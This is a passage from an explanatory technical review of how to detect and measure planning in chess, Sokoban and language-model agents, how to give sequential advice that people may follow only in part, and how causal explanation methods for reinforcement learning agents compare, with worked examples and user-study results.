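In chess, a third option is closer to forbidding a move. The network's input is the whole board, so a researcher can add a black piece that guards h4 and check whether the network still moves the knight. This gives the network the relevant information before it chooses and leaves its weights unchanged. But the extra piece may also change the position in other ways, so a change in the network's choice could have another cause.

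*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that its look-ahead varies greatly from position to position. It also found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves rather than only one. If so, the effect of forbidding a later move would depend on how good the network's alternatives are, which patching a single square doesn't measure.

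A network can also find a good continuation and still choose another move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that the network in some sense "forgets". According to the paper, look-ahead still works on these puzzles, but learned priors override it. In such a position, the network may represent a sacrifice and its follow-up correctly but give the sacrifice a low probability. The link score would then be low too, because it can't exceed that probability. A low score therefore shows that a plan has little influence on the network's choice, but the network may still have worked out the plan.

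### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Leela's network learned to play chess as part of a system that searches. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that has no built-in search or model of its environment. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle where it must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Since it can't pull boxes, one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so a good player has to think ahead.

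The agent is a recurrent network, which carries information over from one step to the next, and it processes each position three times before it moves. The researchers suspected that it stores a plan square by square. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Either answer could also be "never".

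The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. This comparison matters because the board alone makes some pushes more likely than others. Each probe was given the activations for a single square and had only 160 parameters, so it could hardly have computed the solution itself.

Together, the probes' outputs map the route the agent plans to take. Bush and colleagues watched these maps change while the agent was processing a position. In one example, the agent first planned an obvious but impossible route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it extended a plan forwards from a box or backwards from a target, often working on several parts at once. The researchers compare this to a search that runs from both ends at the same time.

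A map that predicts the agent's behaviour could be a by-product with no influence on it. The researchers therefore changed the activations that represent the plan. This steered the agent into forming and carrying out a plan of their choice, so the represented plan does affect what the agent does.

Steering an agent towards a new plan also differs from removing a decision from its old plan. The experiment shows that the agent acts on its plan as a whole, but doesn't measure how much its next push depends on one later push. A researcher could test this by adding a wall that makes the later push impossible and comparing the probability of the next push with and without the wall. The agent can see walls and has trained on many different levels, so it could adapt without retraining. The wall should block only the later push, because the next push may also change if the wall blocks a path the agent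 needs to walk along.

The probes could help explain the result of such a test. If the next push becomes less likely and the map shows a new route for the same box, the agent has probably replanned. If the map still shows the old route through the new wall, the agent may have changed its behaviour without representing the route as blocked.

### Plans that language models write down

Some language models write out their reasoning before they act, but the written plan may have little to do with how the model chooses its action. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examines how models reason about games, describing possible moves and the replies to them. The text has the structure of a search several moves deep, but the study finds that the models choose moves myopically, without being guided by the deeper search. Stronger human players, by contrast,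 owe their skill to looking further ahead. Part of the evidence comes from changing the reasoning text, in which individual paragraphs belong to particular candidate moves.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play a game on a 3-by-3 board. In one position, the model wrote that a certain move would force a win after the opponent's reply. It misdescribed the board in the same text, but its move was optimal. According to the paper, such cases suggest that the model responds to features of the prompt and doesn't search internally.

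Playing the optimal move in that position is weak evidence of skill, though. Only two squares were free, and the opponent could win after either move, so both were equally good. The promised win didn't exist, so there would have been no winning follow-up to remove when computing a link score for the move.

Language models can plan ahead without writing the plan down. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before writing a line of text, the model represents a goal for it, and this goal influences the words leading up to it. The evidence covers planning within a single line, a much shorter horizon than a model's written reasoning may suggest.

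## How does advice change when it may be followed only in part?

An adviser can compare an optimal policy with what a person does now and recommend the differences. But each decision in an optimal policy is chosen on the assumption that every later decision will be optimal too. If a recommended decision helps only if the person also follows a later one, adopting it alone may leave them worse off than having no advice.

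In the two-state example, suppose a person always takes A₁, for a total reward of 2. They are advised to take A₂ at both steps but do so only at the first. Their total falls to 1.5 under delayed rewards but rises to 2.5 under equal rewards. The link score distinguishes these cases, so Hüyük and Doshi-Velez propose using it to identify which recommendations a person can safely follow without following the others.

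People ignore much of the advice they get. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. But overriding raised profits on products whose sales were growing, perhaps because the merchants had information about these products that the tool lacked.

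### A shortcut that needs two preparations

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez studied the problem in a family of randomly generated environments called Shortcuts. An agent starts at the first of N nodes and has to reach the last. Each move to the next node subtracts 1 from its reward, and arriving adds N. A shortcut jumps over several nodes, but it opens only after the agent has made certain preparations at the start, each of which subtracts C. If a shortcut replaces n moves and needs k preparations, the jump subtracts n − 2kC. The preparations and the jump together subtract n − kC, which is kC less than moving node by node.

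The experiments used C = 0.1. Suppose a shortcut replaces four moves and needs two preparations. Ignoring discounting, the penalty for walking is 4. An agent that makes both preparations incurs a penalty of 0.2 for them and 3.6 for the jump, so it does 0.2 better than by just walking. An agent that makes only one incurs a penalty of 0.1 for it and still has to walk, so it does 0.1 worse.

The advice is a list of preparations because the agent that receives it takes any available shortcut without being told to, but makes a preparation only if someone recommends it.

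Suppose an environment contains this shortcut, which needs preparations P1 and P2, and another one further along that needs only P3. The best advice is to make all three preparations. The gain depends on which of them the agent makes:

| Preparations made | Gain over walking |
|---|---|
| P1 only, or P2 only | −0.1 |
| P3 only | 0.1 |
| P1 and P2 | 0.2 |
| P3 and either P1 or P2 | 0 |
| All three | 0.3 |

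### Grouping linked recommendations

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez compared three ways of presenting such a list. "Pick-and-choose" advice gives the agent the list without comment, and the agent may adopt any part of it. "All-or-nothing" advice warns that the recommendations may depend on one another, so the agent adopts either all of them or none. "Strategy-aware" advice uses link scores to sort the recommendations into groups, and the agent adopts or rejects each group as a whole. Algorithm 2 in their paper forms the groups:

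1. Start a separate group for each recommendation.
2. Treat that recommendation as the set-up and each of the others in turn as the pay-off, and compute the link score.
3. Add to the group every pay-off whose score is clearly above 0.

In the example, the order of the preparations doesn't matter, so a soft-optimal planner at a low temperature has a probability of about 1/3 of starting with each one. If P2 is unavailable, P1 is useless and the probability of starting with it falls to almost 0, so the score from P1 to P2 is about 1/3. The probability of starting with P3 rises to almost 1, so the score from P3 to P2 is about −2/3. The algorithm groups P1 with P2 and leaves P3 on its own.

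The threshold for "clearly above 0" was 0.1, which suits a planner that recommends all five preparations. If it recommends fewer, each one starts with a higher probability, and a real link is even further above the threshold.

Because the preparations have no fixed order, the algorithm computes the score in both directions, and the two results can differ. Suppose P1 alone opens one shortcut, while P1 and P2 together open another. Making only P1 gains 0.1, and making only P2 loses 0.1. The algorithm leaves P1 in a group of its own but groups P2 with P1, so the agent can adopt P1 alone but P2 only with P1. Pairwise scores can still miss a dependence, for instance when either of two later decisions would be enough to justify an earlier one.

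### The comparison in 100 environments

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez generated 100 environments, each with ten nodes, five shortcuts and five possible preparations. For each way of presenting the advice, they evaluated every set of recommendations that the agent could adopt without splitting a group. For each number of recommendations adopted, they recorded the average and worst performance, then averaged both over the environments.

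With pick-and-choose advice, the worst case tended to be worse than the agent's original policy. All-or-nothing advice never made the agent worse off, but it brought large improvements only if the agent adopted many recommendations. Strategy-aware advice was also safe, and it helped even agents that adopted only a few.

In the three-preparation example, an agent that adopts one recommendation at random loses 0.03 on average and 0.1 at worst. All-or-nothing advice is no use to an agent willing to make only one change. With strategy-aware advice, the only change recommended on its own is P3, which gains 0.1.

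The simulated agent in this experiment suited the method because it never split a group and it used every shortcut it had opened. A person might agree to make both preparations and forget one, or make both and then overlook the shortcut. Grouping helps when a person would deliberately follow only parts of a plan, but it doesn't help much when they mean to follow the whole plan and fail.

### Planning for advice that people sometimes ignore

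Grand-Clément and Pauphilet change what the adviser recommends, but not how the advice is presented. In their model, a person has a *baseline policy*, what they would do without advice. In each state, the person follows the recommendation with probability θ, the *adherence level*, and otherwise follows the baseline policy.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example of how badly optimal advice can turn out. A person's routine leads to a good state that earns 1 at every step from then on. The adviser recommends a detour that earns an extra 0.1 on the way to the same good state. But if the person falls back on habit halfway through the detour, they end up in a bad state that earns −1 at every step from then on. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compare the halfway point to a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing.

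With a discount factor of 0.5, the routine is worth 0.5 and the full detour 0.55. At an adherence level of θ, the person expects to earn

$$0.5+\theta(\theta-0.95).$$

Someone who follows half of the recommendations gets 0.275, just over half what they would get by ignoring the adviser. The advice is worth giving only if they follow it more than 95% of the time. As the discount factor approaches 1, the loss grows without limit for any adherence level between 0 and 1.

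An optimal planner takes the detour only because it can continue to the good state, so the link score between the two steps is 1. The harm comes from mixing the two policies within one sequence. If the person flipped a fair coin once to decide whether to follow all of the advice or none of it, they would earn 0.525 on average.

The remedy is to take the lapses into account while planning. The adviser computes the value of each state as

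$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{\theta\,Q(s,a)+(1-\theta)\sum_b \pi_{\text{base}}(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b)\Big\},$$

where the values Q on the right use the same V for the states that follow. The adviser chooses only the first term, because the person's habits determine the second. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this is an ordinary planning problem with adjusted rewards and transition probabilities, so standard algorithms can solve it. With advice adjusted in this way, the person never does worse on average than under the baseline, and their expected return never falls as their adherence rises.

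In Shortcuts, this approach gives a simple rule. Suppose the adviser recommends all k preparations for one shortcut in advance, and the agent makes each of them independently with probability θ. The expected gain is

$$kC\,\theta\,(2\theta^{k-1}-1),$$

which is positive only if θ is above 0.5 for two preparations, 0.71 for three and 0.84 for five. An adviser that can watch the agent does better. If it recommends the second of two preparations only after the agent has made the first, the advice pays off from an adherence level of 1/3.

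Advice doesn't need to be adjusted for partial adherence when decisions don't affect one another. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if a person's actions affect only the immediate reward and not the next state, the same recommendations are best at every adherence level. This applies, for example, to a doctor who treats a series of unrelated patients. Such decisions also have link scores of 0 for an optimal planner with a single best action in each state, because removing a later option doesn't change which earlier choice is best.

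Between these extremes, the loss from ignoring adherence depends on what the person would do without advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet calculated it for a machine that wears out over time, whose operator must choose between repairing it and waiting. If the operator would never repair the machine without advice, the usual optimal policy earns up to 13.3% less than advice adjusted for adherence, although the two are identical once adherence reaches 0.88. If the operator already repairs the machine when it breaks down, the loss is at most about 4%.

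Using the model requires estimates of the baseline policy and the adherence level. The model leaves out the reasons people depart from the advice. In the main version, adherence is the same in every state, but people may follow easy recommendations and ignore difficult ones.

### Choosing moves that a player can follow up

Someone who follows a recommendation may still be unable to carry out the plan behind it. A chess engine's move, for example, is often strong only if the player finds the right continuation. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani et al., 2026) therefore recommends the move that gives the best expected result if the player carries on in their usual way. This is the best possible rule when the adviser can step in only once per game and knows how the player behaves.

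The researchers estimated that behaviour with a neural network trained on 256 million positions from online games by players of many strengths. Given a position and a rating, the network predicts which move a player of that rating would make and the game's likely result. They compared its recommendations with those of Stockfish, a very strong chess engine that assumes perfect play from both sides.

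In the first simulations, the network also played the rest of the game. With one recommendation per game, simulated players rated 800 won over 2 percentage points more often when the move was chosen for their level than when it was Stockfish's. For those rated 2400, the difference was only about 0.3 points. Strong players are better at following up Stockfish's moves, so they gain less from avoiding them.

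The advantage also depended on how often the adviser chose the move. The network's recommendations were better than Stockfish's when the adviser chose up to half of the moves for players rated 800, but only up to about 5% for players rated 2400. Beyond these limits, Stockfish's moves won more often. When the adviser also makes most of the later moves, Stockfish's assumption that strong play will follow is closer to the truth than the assumption that the player will continue alone.

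Twenty players then each played 30 fast games against the network. Each game started from a selected position in which a typical human move, Stockfish's move or the network's move had already been played, and the players continued on their own. In all these positions, the simulations had predicted that the network's move would do at least 20 percentage points better than the alternatives. Among players rated below 2000, it did significantly better than both, and its lead over Stockfish's move exceeded 35 points among the weakest. Among the strongest players, it did no better than Stockfish's move.

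The study confirms that people can lose by following moves they don't know how to continue. It provides little evidence of how much this kind of advice would improve ordinary games, because the researchers chose positions where they expected a large difference. The players also couldn't reject the recommended move, because it was already on the board. The network predicted the same advantage at every level, whereas the real advantage ranged from more than 35 points to nothing, and such errors in a model of the player carry over to any advice that relies on it.

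Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied a similar problem with engines on both sides. In one of their games, each team consists of a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decides which one plays it. The weak engine was a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, who are better than about a fifth of the players on Lichess. The strong engine has to leave positions that its partner can handle, because the partner may make the team's next move.

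The most successful strong engine took into account who might make the next two moves and what each player would be likely to play. Paired with a weak partner, it scored 66.5% against Leela and Leela's weak partner, counting a draw as half a win. In ordinary chess against Leela, it scored only 14%. Its own moves reduced its chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.16 for Leela's moves. But its weak partner's moves reduced that chance by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner.

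Some of this difference came from hurting the weak opponent rather than helping the partner. The engine set traps that made the opponent's next move about 1.4 points worse. An adviser whose user faces no opponent can't gain anything this way.

Hamade and colleagues also paired the engine with 23 models of individual Lichess players while it planned using a generic Maia. It still beat Leela's team in most cases, but the median score fell to 53.3%. Engines designed to partner with Maia failed when paired with a weakened Stockfish of similar strength, so an adviser may need to know how a person plays as well as how strong they are.

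### Tips for running a kitchen

*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) tested sequential advice on people who were free to ignore it. Participants managed a virtual kitchen, assigning chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server. They had to complete four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The workers differ in speed, so leaving one idle until a suitable task comes up can save time.

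An algorithm compared records of earlier players with an optimal policy and chose a single short tip. It valued each change by its effect on the final result, assuming optimal play afterwards. The researchers compared this tip with no tip, the tip experienced players recommended most often, and a tip based only on how often the optimal policy takes an action.

In the easier version of the game (1,317 participants), 35% of those who saw the algorithm's tip played optimally in the final round, compared with 24–29% in the other groups. In the harder version (1,011 participants), the chef left after two rounds, and the algorithm's tip was "Server should cook twice", which frees the sous-chef for plating later. In the final round, 19% of those who saw this tip played optimally, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

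The frequency-based tip for the harder version was "Sous-chef should plate twice". This is part of the optimal policy, but participants who saw it did worse than those who saw no tip. Bastani and colleagues suggest that it misled them, because plating comes at the end of the game and the bottleneck is cooking. The tip describes a late action but leaves out the earlier ones that make it worthwhile.

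The tip's wording may have contributed to the problem, because it left out the state. In the two-state example, "take A₂ in S₂" is harmless even on its own, because a person who never enters S₂ never uses it. A tip that doesn't name the state can lead people to take the action where it doesn't help.

Participants were slow to accept the algorithm's tip because they had just learned not to give cooking to the server, who is slow at it. More of them followed the experienced players' tip to let the server cook once, which was closer to their habits but ruled out the best result. Over the four rounds, the share who followed the algorithm's tip more than doubled. Some wrote afterwards that they had ignored it at first and changed their minds after trying it.

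Those who saw the algorithm's tip also became more likely than the other groups to adopt parts of the optimal policy that nobody had shown them, such as having the server chop once, so they apparently worked out some of the linked decisions for themselves. They could do this because they played the same game several times and a bad round did them little harm, whereas a patient choosing a treatment may not get a second attempt.

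### Showing where the advice leads

An adviser can also show people the steps that should follow a recommendation. *ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) does this for advisers that first predict what will happen and then recommend an action learned by reinforcement learning. In one example, a taxi driver works in a city divided into a 20-by-20 grid, and earns 10 for each completed trip and loses 1 for every ten minutes without a passenger.

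The explanation is a map of the city, divided into cells. Colours show how demand compares with the number of available taxis, and an arrow in each cell shows the adviser's recommendation there. Darker arrows mark cells where the choice matters more. Labels mark the driver's position, the recommended next cell and the cells the adviser would recommend after that. The driver can also look up which factors contributed most to the predicted demand in each labelled cell.

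The researchers compared these maps with a standard method that shows how strongly each input influenced the recommendation. In the taxi example, the standard method needed five separate maps per step. In a user study based on a game, participants with the new explanations earned more, chose their actions faster and were more satisfied. The two explanations differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the arrows contributed.

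The arrows show the way from the recommended cell to the later ones, but not whether the first step is still worthwhile if the driver follows only that part of the advice. A link score would show this. If the score is close to 0, the driver can take the first step and decide about the rest later.

### Comparing the remedies

For the shortcut with two preparations, suppose a person makes each recommended preparation with probability 0.4, independently of the other.

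| Advice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Recommend both preparations in advance | −0.016 |
| Recommend the second only after the person has made the first | 0.008 |
| Recommend both, with an explanation that raises the probability to 0.6 | 0.024 |
| Offer both as a group, which the person adopts as a whole with probability 0.4 | 0.08 |

Grouping has the largest effect here, but only because the last row assumes that a person who is told two steps belong together will treat them that way. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez built this assumption into their simulated agent. If the person still decides about each step separately, the group loses 0.016, like any other list. A test with people would have to measure how often they split a group after hearing that its parts depend on each other.

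An adviser can group steps without knowing anything about the person, because the link scores come from the adviser's own planner. This makes grouping attractive for a new user or a large, varied audience. It works best when the person can carry out every step and only has to decide whether to do so. A weak chess player may accept a sacrifice and its follow-up as a package, but still fail to find the right move when the opponent replies unexpectedly.

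Planning around the person's habits suits that situation better, but it requires data about the person. It can also hold people back. If the adviser predicts someone will probably not finish a better plan, it may recommend their old routine, even if they would have finished the plan. Grouping doesn't have this drawback, since it offers the whole plan and leaves the choice to the person.

Explanations can make people more willing to follow advice, but this may do harm if they still follow only part of it. In the detour example, someone who follows 10% of the recommendations expects to earn 0.415. If an explanation persuades them to follow 40%, they expect to earn only 0.28, because they start the detour more often and still usually fail to complete it. An adviser that explains its recommendations without also grouping or adjusting them therefore has to persuade people to follow almost all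 of its advice.

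## How do other causal explanations connect an agent's decisions?

A strategic link score measures whether an agent would still fetch the key if it knew the door was blocked. Other causal methods also connect the key to the door, but they can give different answers about the same agent. The table compares them for the ordinary agent and the collector, which gets an extra reward of 6 for picking up the key. As before, the trip takes 14 steps with the key and the door, 20 on the winding path, and 24 if the agent fetches the key but doesn't go through the door. Both agents always take the best route and don't discount, so they behave identically.

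| Method | Question about fetching the key | Ordinary agent | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link | Does it provide something that a later action needs? | Yes, for the door | Yes, for the door |
| Opportunity chain | Which later action does it enable? | Going through the door | Going through the door |
| Belief map | What did the agent expect to do next? | Go through the door | Go through the door |
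| Causal policy ranking | How much reward would a random move lose? | 1 | 1 |
| Causal model of the planning | Would the agent have acted differently if the door hadn't worked? | Yes | No |
| Strategic link score | How much less likely is it if the door is unavailable? | 1 | 0 |

Only the last two methods tell the agents apart, because only they involve planning again under changed conditions.

### Causal links in classical planning

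In classical planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. If one action makes a fact true and a later action needs that fact, a *causal link* connects them. For example, picking up the key is linked to going through the door, because the agent must have the key to go through.

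Some planners use these links to order actions. If a plan also includes handing the key to a guard, for example, the planner has to place that step after opening the door, because handing over the key earlier would break the link.

The link depends only on the plan and on what each action does, so it is the same for the ordinary agent, the collector and an agent that wandered through the maze at random. A strong dependence can also exist without a direct link. In the maze where one door needs two keys, no causal link connects the keys, even though the score from the first to the second is 1.

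Finding causal links requires a list of every action's preconditions and effects. Many reinforcement learning agents learn without a model of their environment, so researchers have to get this information another way.

### Causal graphs for trained agents

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, build an *action influence model*. Each node in the model's graph is a variable that describes the agent's situation. An arrow labelled with an action means that the action makes one variable depend on another. In their version of the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, the number of soldiers after a training action depends on the numbers of barracks and supply depots. A person decides where the arrows go, and regression models estimate the size of each effect from the agent's training data.

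To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the rewards at the end of the graph. It reports only the start and end of this chain to keep the explanation short. For a "why not" question, it compares the current situation with one in which the other action would have been right. In one example, the agent built a supply depot when it could have built barracks. It had one depot and the model estimated that it should have three, so the program explained that more depots were desirable because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

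For the maze, someone could draw a graph that leads from having the key, to being past the door, to reaching the target. The explanation would be that the agent fetched the key to get past the door and reach the target. The explanation for the collector would be the same unless the person drawing the graph knew about the collector's extra reward. If they did, the graph would contain two reasons for fetching the key, but it wouldn't show whether either was enough on its own.

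A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges part of this problem. The regression models describe the environment, not the agent's policy, so they can explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it.

### Opportunity chains

The follow-up paper adds *opportunity chains*, a concept from psychological research on how people explain events. In an opportunity chain, A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm makes it possible for someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. In the maze, fetching the key enables the agent to go through the door, and going through the door makes it arrive early.

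The researchers chose this concept after 30 people wrote 240 explanations of the behaviour of agents playing StarCraft II. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers. According to the paper's introduction, the explanations mostly referred to a future action that depended on the current one. The counts support a weaker claim, because such references came third, after mentions of the agent's actions and of features of the situation. The category also included any reference to time, such as wanting to train soldiers "right away", whether or not one action depended on another. A third of the participants had read causal explanations of the agent beforehand, which may have influenced what they wrote.

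To produce such explanations automatically, the researchers trained a small recurrent network to predict the *distal action*, the later action that depends most on the current one. They trained it on records of the agent's behaviour, using the next action on the same chain of the causal graph as the correct answer. The network therefore learned which action usually comes next, and the claim that one action enables the other came from the hand-drawn graph.

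The method also uses a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. A variable counts as a reason only if it lies on the relevant causal chain and the tree checks it, which brings the explanation closer to the agent's actual policy. In all six test environments, the tree predicted the agent's next action more accurately than the action influence model did. The improvement ranged from less than 1 percentage point in a lunar landing task to 19 points in a task where a car must climb a hill.

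In the maze, both agents go through the door after fetching the key, so the network would predict the same distal action for both. The resulting explanation, that the agent fetched the key so that it could go through the door, would be correct for the ordinary agent but misleading for the collector.

Opportunity chains and the link score both relate actions to other actions, but the link score also tests whether the agent would have made the earlier decision without the later one.

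### What the agent expected to happen

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites an estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions. It defines a reinforcement learning agent's intended outcome as the future on which the agent bases its estimate of an action's value.

They record this future in a *belief map*. For an action a in state s, the map H(s,a) contains one number for every possible decision, which is how often the agent expects to make that decision from then on, with later occurrences discounted. The agent learns the map alongside its action values. For Q-learning, the update is

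$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\eta\,\big[\mathbf 1_{s,a}+\gamma\,H(s',a^*)-H(s,a)\big],$$

where η is the learning rate, a* is the action with the highest estimated value in the next state s′, and **1** with the subscript s,a stands for a map with a 1 at the current decision and 0 everywhere else. Q-learning updates its values in the same way, but with the reward in place of this map. If we multiply every entry of the belief map by the reward for that decision and add up the results, we therefore get the action's value. Yau and colleagues prove that the two match exactly throughout training if the agent stores both in tables that start at 0. The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, which start from random weights.

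In the maze, the ordinary agent's belief map for turning off towards the key has a 1 for each of the 14 decisions on its route, including going through the door. Each decision earns −1, so turning off is worth −14. The collector has the same map, but picking up the key earns it −1 + 6 = 5, so turning off is worth −8.

Comparing these products would show the collector's extra reward, but not whether it is large enough to make the door irrelevant. A reward of 6 is large enough, but a reward of 3 wouldn't be, because fetching the key with the door blocked would then total −21, which is worse than the winding path's −20. The belief map can't show this because it covers only the route the agent expected to take.

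A belief map can reveal mistaken expectations that we wouldn't see by just running the agent. Yau and colleagues trained an agent to play blackjack using only a small, fixed set of past experience. Its belief map showed an exaggerated chance of going bust after drawing another card, which explained why the agent stopped drawing too early. Similarly, if someone blocks the door in the maze after training, the belief map will still show the agent going through it.

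The agent has to learn the map during training, because its values alone don't determine what it expected. Yau and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent chooses between two branches, each of which then offers a choice between rewards of 2 and 1. The starting state is worth 2 whichever branch the agent plans to take. Someone who knew all the later values and the real transition dynamics could work out where each branch leads, but those dynamics may differ from what the agent experienced in training.

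### How much a decision matters

McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, measure how much each decision contributes to the agent's reward. They replace one decision with a random action, let the agent continue with its usual policy, and calculate the average loss:

$$C(s_t,a_t)=V_{\pi,a_t}(s_0)-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\text{random}}\big[V_{\pi,a'}(s_0)\big].$$

Here V is the expected total reward from the starting state s₀, and the subscripts mean that the agent follows its policy π except at step t, when it takes the action shown. The researcher doesn't need to retrain the agent or know how its policy works.

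Suppose that, at the fork in the maze, one of the four moves leads towards the key, another leads along the winding path, and the other two run into walls. Moving towards the key loses nothing, running into a wall wastes one step, and stepping along the winding path wastes two, because the agent turns back. The average loss is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1, and it is the same for the collector, which also turns back. Most other decisions in a corridor, including going through the door, also have an average loss of about 1, so the ranking wouldn't single out the key or the door.

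A decision can be very important without depending on any later one. Suppose the agent has to walk past a lava pit before the fork, and falling in loses it 100. A random move there might take the agent forward, back, into a wall or into the pit, so the average loss is (0 + 2 + 1 + 100)/4, or about 26. Walking straight ahead is by far the most important decision on the route, but its score towards going through the door is 0 because the agent has to pass the pit whichever route it takes afterwards.

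Fetching the key is the opposite case, with a score of 1 and an average loss of only 1 step. The contrast is stronger if the door saves 5 steps instead of 10. The route with the key then takes 19 steps, one fewer than the winding path. A random move at the fork loses only 0.75 steps on average, but the score is still 1, since an optimal agent fetches the key only because of the door. A ranking is therefore useful for finding the moments when a mistake would be most harmful, but not for finding a decision's purpose.

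McNamee and Chockler tested their ranking by simplifying policies, keeping the agent's own actions in the highest-ranked states and using random actions in all other states. In 20 small grid worlds with lava, the simplified agents came closer to the original reward as they kept more of the original decisions. An earlier ranking method by Pouget and colleagues did about equally well. It adapts a technique for finding software bugs, and bases its ranking on how often the agent succeeds or fails when its action in a given state is random.

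Neither result shows how decisions depend on one another, because the formula changes one decision at a time and keeps the rest of the policy fixed. McNamee and Chockler suggest that more advanced causal methods could identify combinations of actions that matter together.

### Causes inside the planning process

The method closest to the link score is in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025). It builds a causal model of the calculation that produces a policy. The model's variables include the rewards, the transition probabilities and the values of states, and the outcome it explains is the agent's action in a particular state. If changing a variable and repeating the calculation leads to a different action, that variable may be a cause of the original action.

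In the maze, we can change the transition at the door so that an agent stays where it is when it tries to go through. When both agents plan again, the ordinary agent takes the winding path, but the collector still fetches the key. The working door is therefore a cause of the ordinary agent's decision to fetch the key, but not of the collector's.

Nashed and colleagues use a definition of cause by Halpern and Pearl that also covers cases with more than one sufficient reason. When a key fits two doors and either one alone is worth the detour, the link score towards each door is 0. Halpern and Pearl's definition lets us test one door while the other is blocked. The detour then depends on the door that is still open, so each door counts as a cause when we test it this way.

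The number of additional changes determines how much *responsibility* a cause has:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+|W|},$$

where |W| is the number of other variables that we have to change before the cause makes a difference. Each of the two doors has a responsibility of 1/2, while the only door in the original maze has a responsibility of 1.

The causal model could also answer a question very similar to the one behind the link score. Nashed and colleagues point out that one can fix the agent's action in a later state and ask why it still takes a certain action now, but they didn't do this in their experiments. Fixing an action restricts the agent more than forbidding one does, unless only two actions are available. At the door, forbidding the step through leaves the agent three other moves, while fixing its action leaves only one.

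The exact version of the method requires a planning problem with a finite horizon, and the researcher has to limit rewards and probabilities to a finite set of values. The number of combinations to check grows so quickly that larger problems require random sampling. The results also depend on the definition of responsibility. For a simulated highway, the researchers used two versions of responsibility and a standard measure called Shapley values to make separate lists of the seven features that best explained an action. On average, any two lists differed by about two or three features.

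### Can people predict the agent better?

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. One group only watched videos of the StarCraft II agent. Another also received explanations naming the variables relevant to an action, and the other two received either a short or a detailed version of the causal explanations. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction scored 2 points and "I don't know" scored 1, for a maximum of 16.

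| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, short | 10.90 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned very little about the agent. The short causal explanations raised the average by 2.4 points, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 4.3. This interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points within each group, so the improvement was roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The improvement over explanations based on relevant variables was about 0.7 standard deviations. The detailed causal explanations were not significantly better than no explanation.

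Participants also rated the explanations and the agent on five-point scales. They rated the short causal explanations 0.7 to 1 point higher than those based on relevant variables for completeness, sufficiency and satisfaction. Their ratings of how well they felt they understood the agent differed by only 0.4 points, which was not significant. The explanations had no significant effect on any of the four measures of trust, which were confidence in the agent and its predictability, reliability and safety. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that it wasn't a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, a good explanation shouldn't have made people trust it more.

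*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports a second test, with 90 people and three scenarios. Each participant saw every scenario and every type of explanation, in different combinations. In two scenarios, they again predicted the agent's next action. In the third, they worked with the agent to build a series of structures and chose their own next action. The table shows the share of correct answers.

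| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Opportunity chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Explanations with opportunity chains were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the earlier causal explanations only when participants worked with the agent. In that scenario, the reported t-test implies an improvement of about 1.1 standard deviations over the earlier explanations, compared with about 0.3 in each of the other two. The ratings followed a similar pattern. In the building scenario, 42% of those who saw opportunity chains gave the top rating for understanding, compared with 19% of those who saw the earlier causal explanations.

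The researchers don't know why the building scenario stood out. One possible reason is that participants had to choose an action that would support the agent, so naming the agent's next important action brought them close to the answer. The new explanations also used the decision tree, unlike the earlier ones, so we can't tell from this study how much of the improvement came from mentioning a future action.

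### Which explanations do people prefer?

Nashed and colleagues ran two studies with about 200 participants each. They asked participants for their opinions of the explanations, but didn't measure whether the explanations helped participants predict what the agent would do or work with it.

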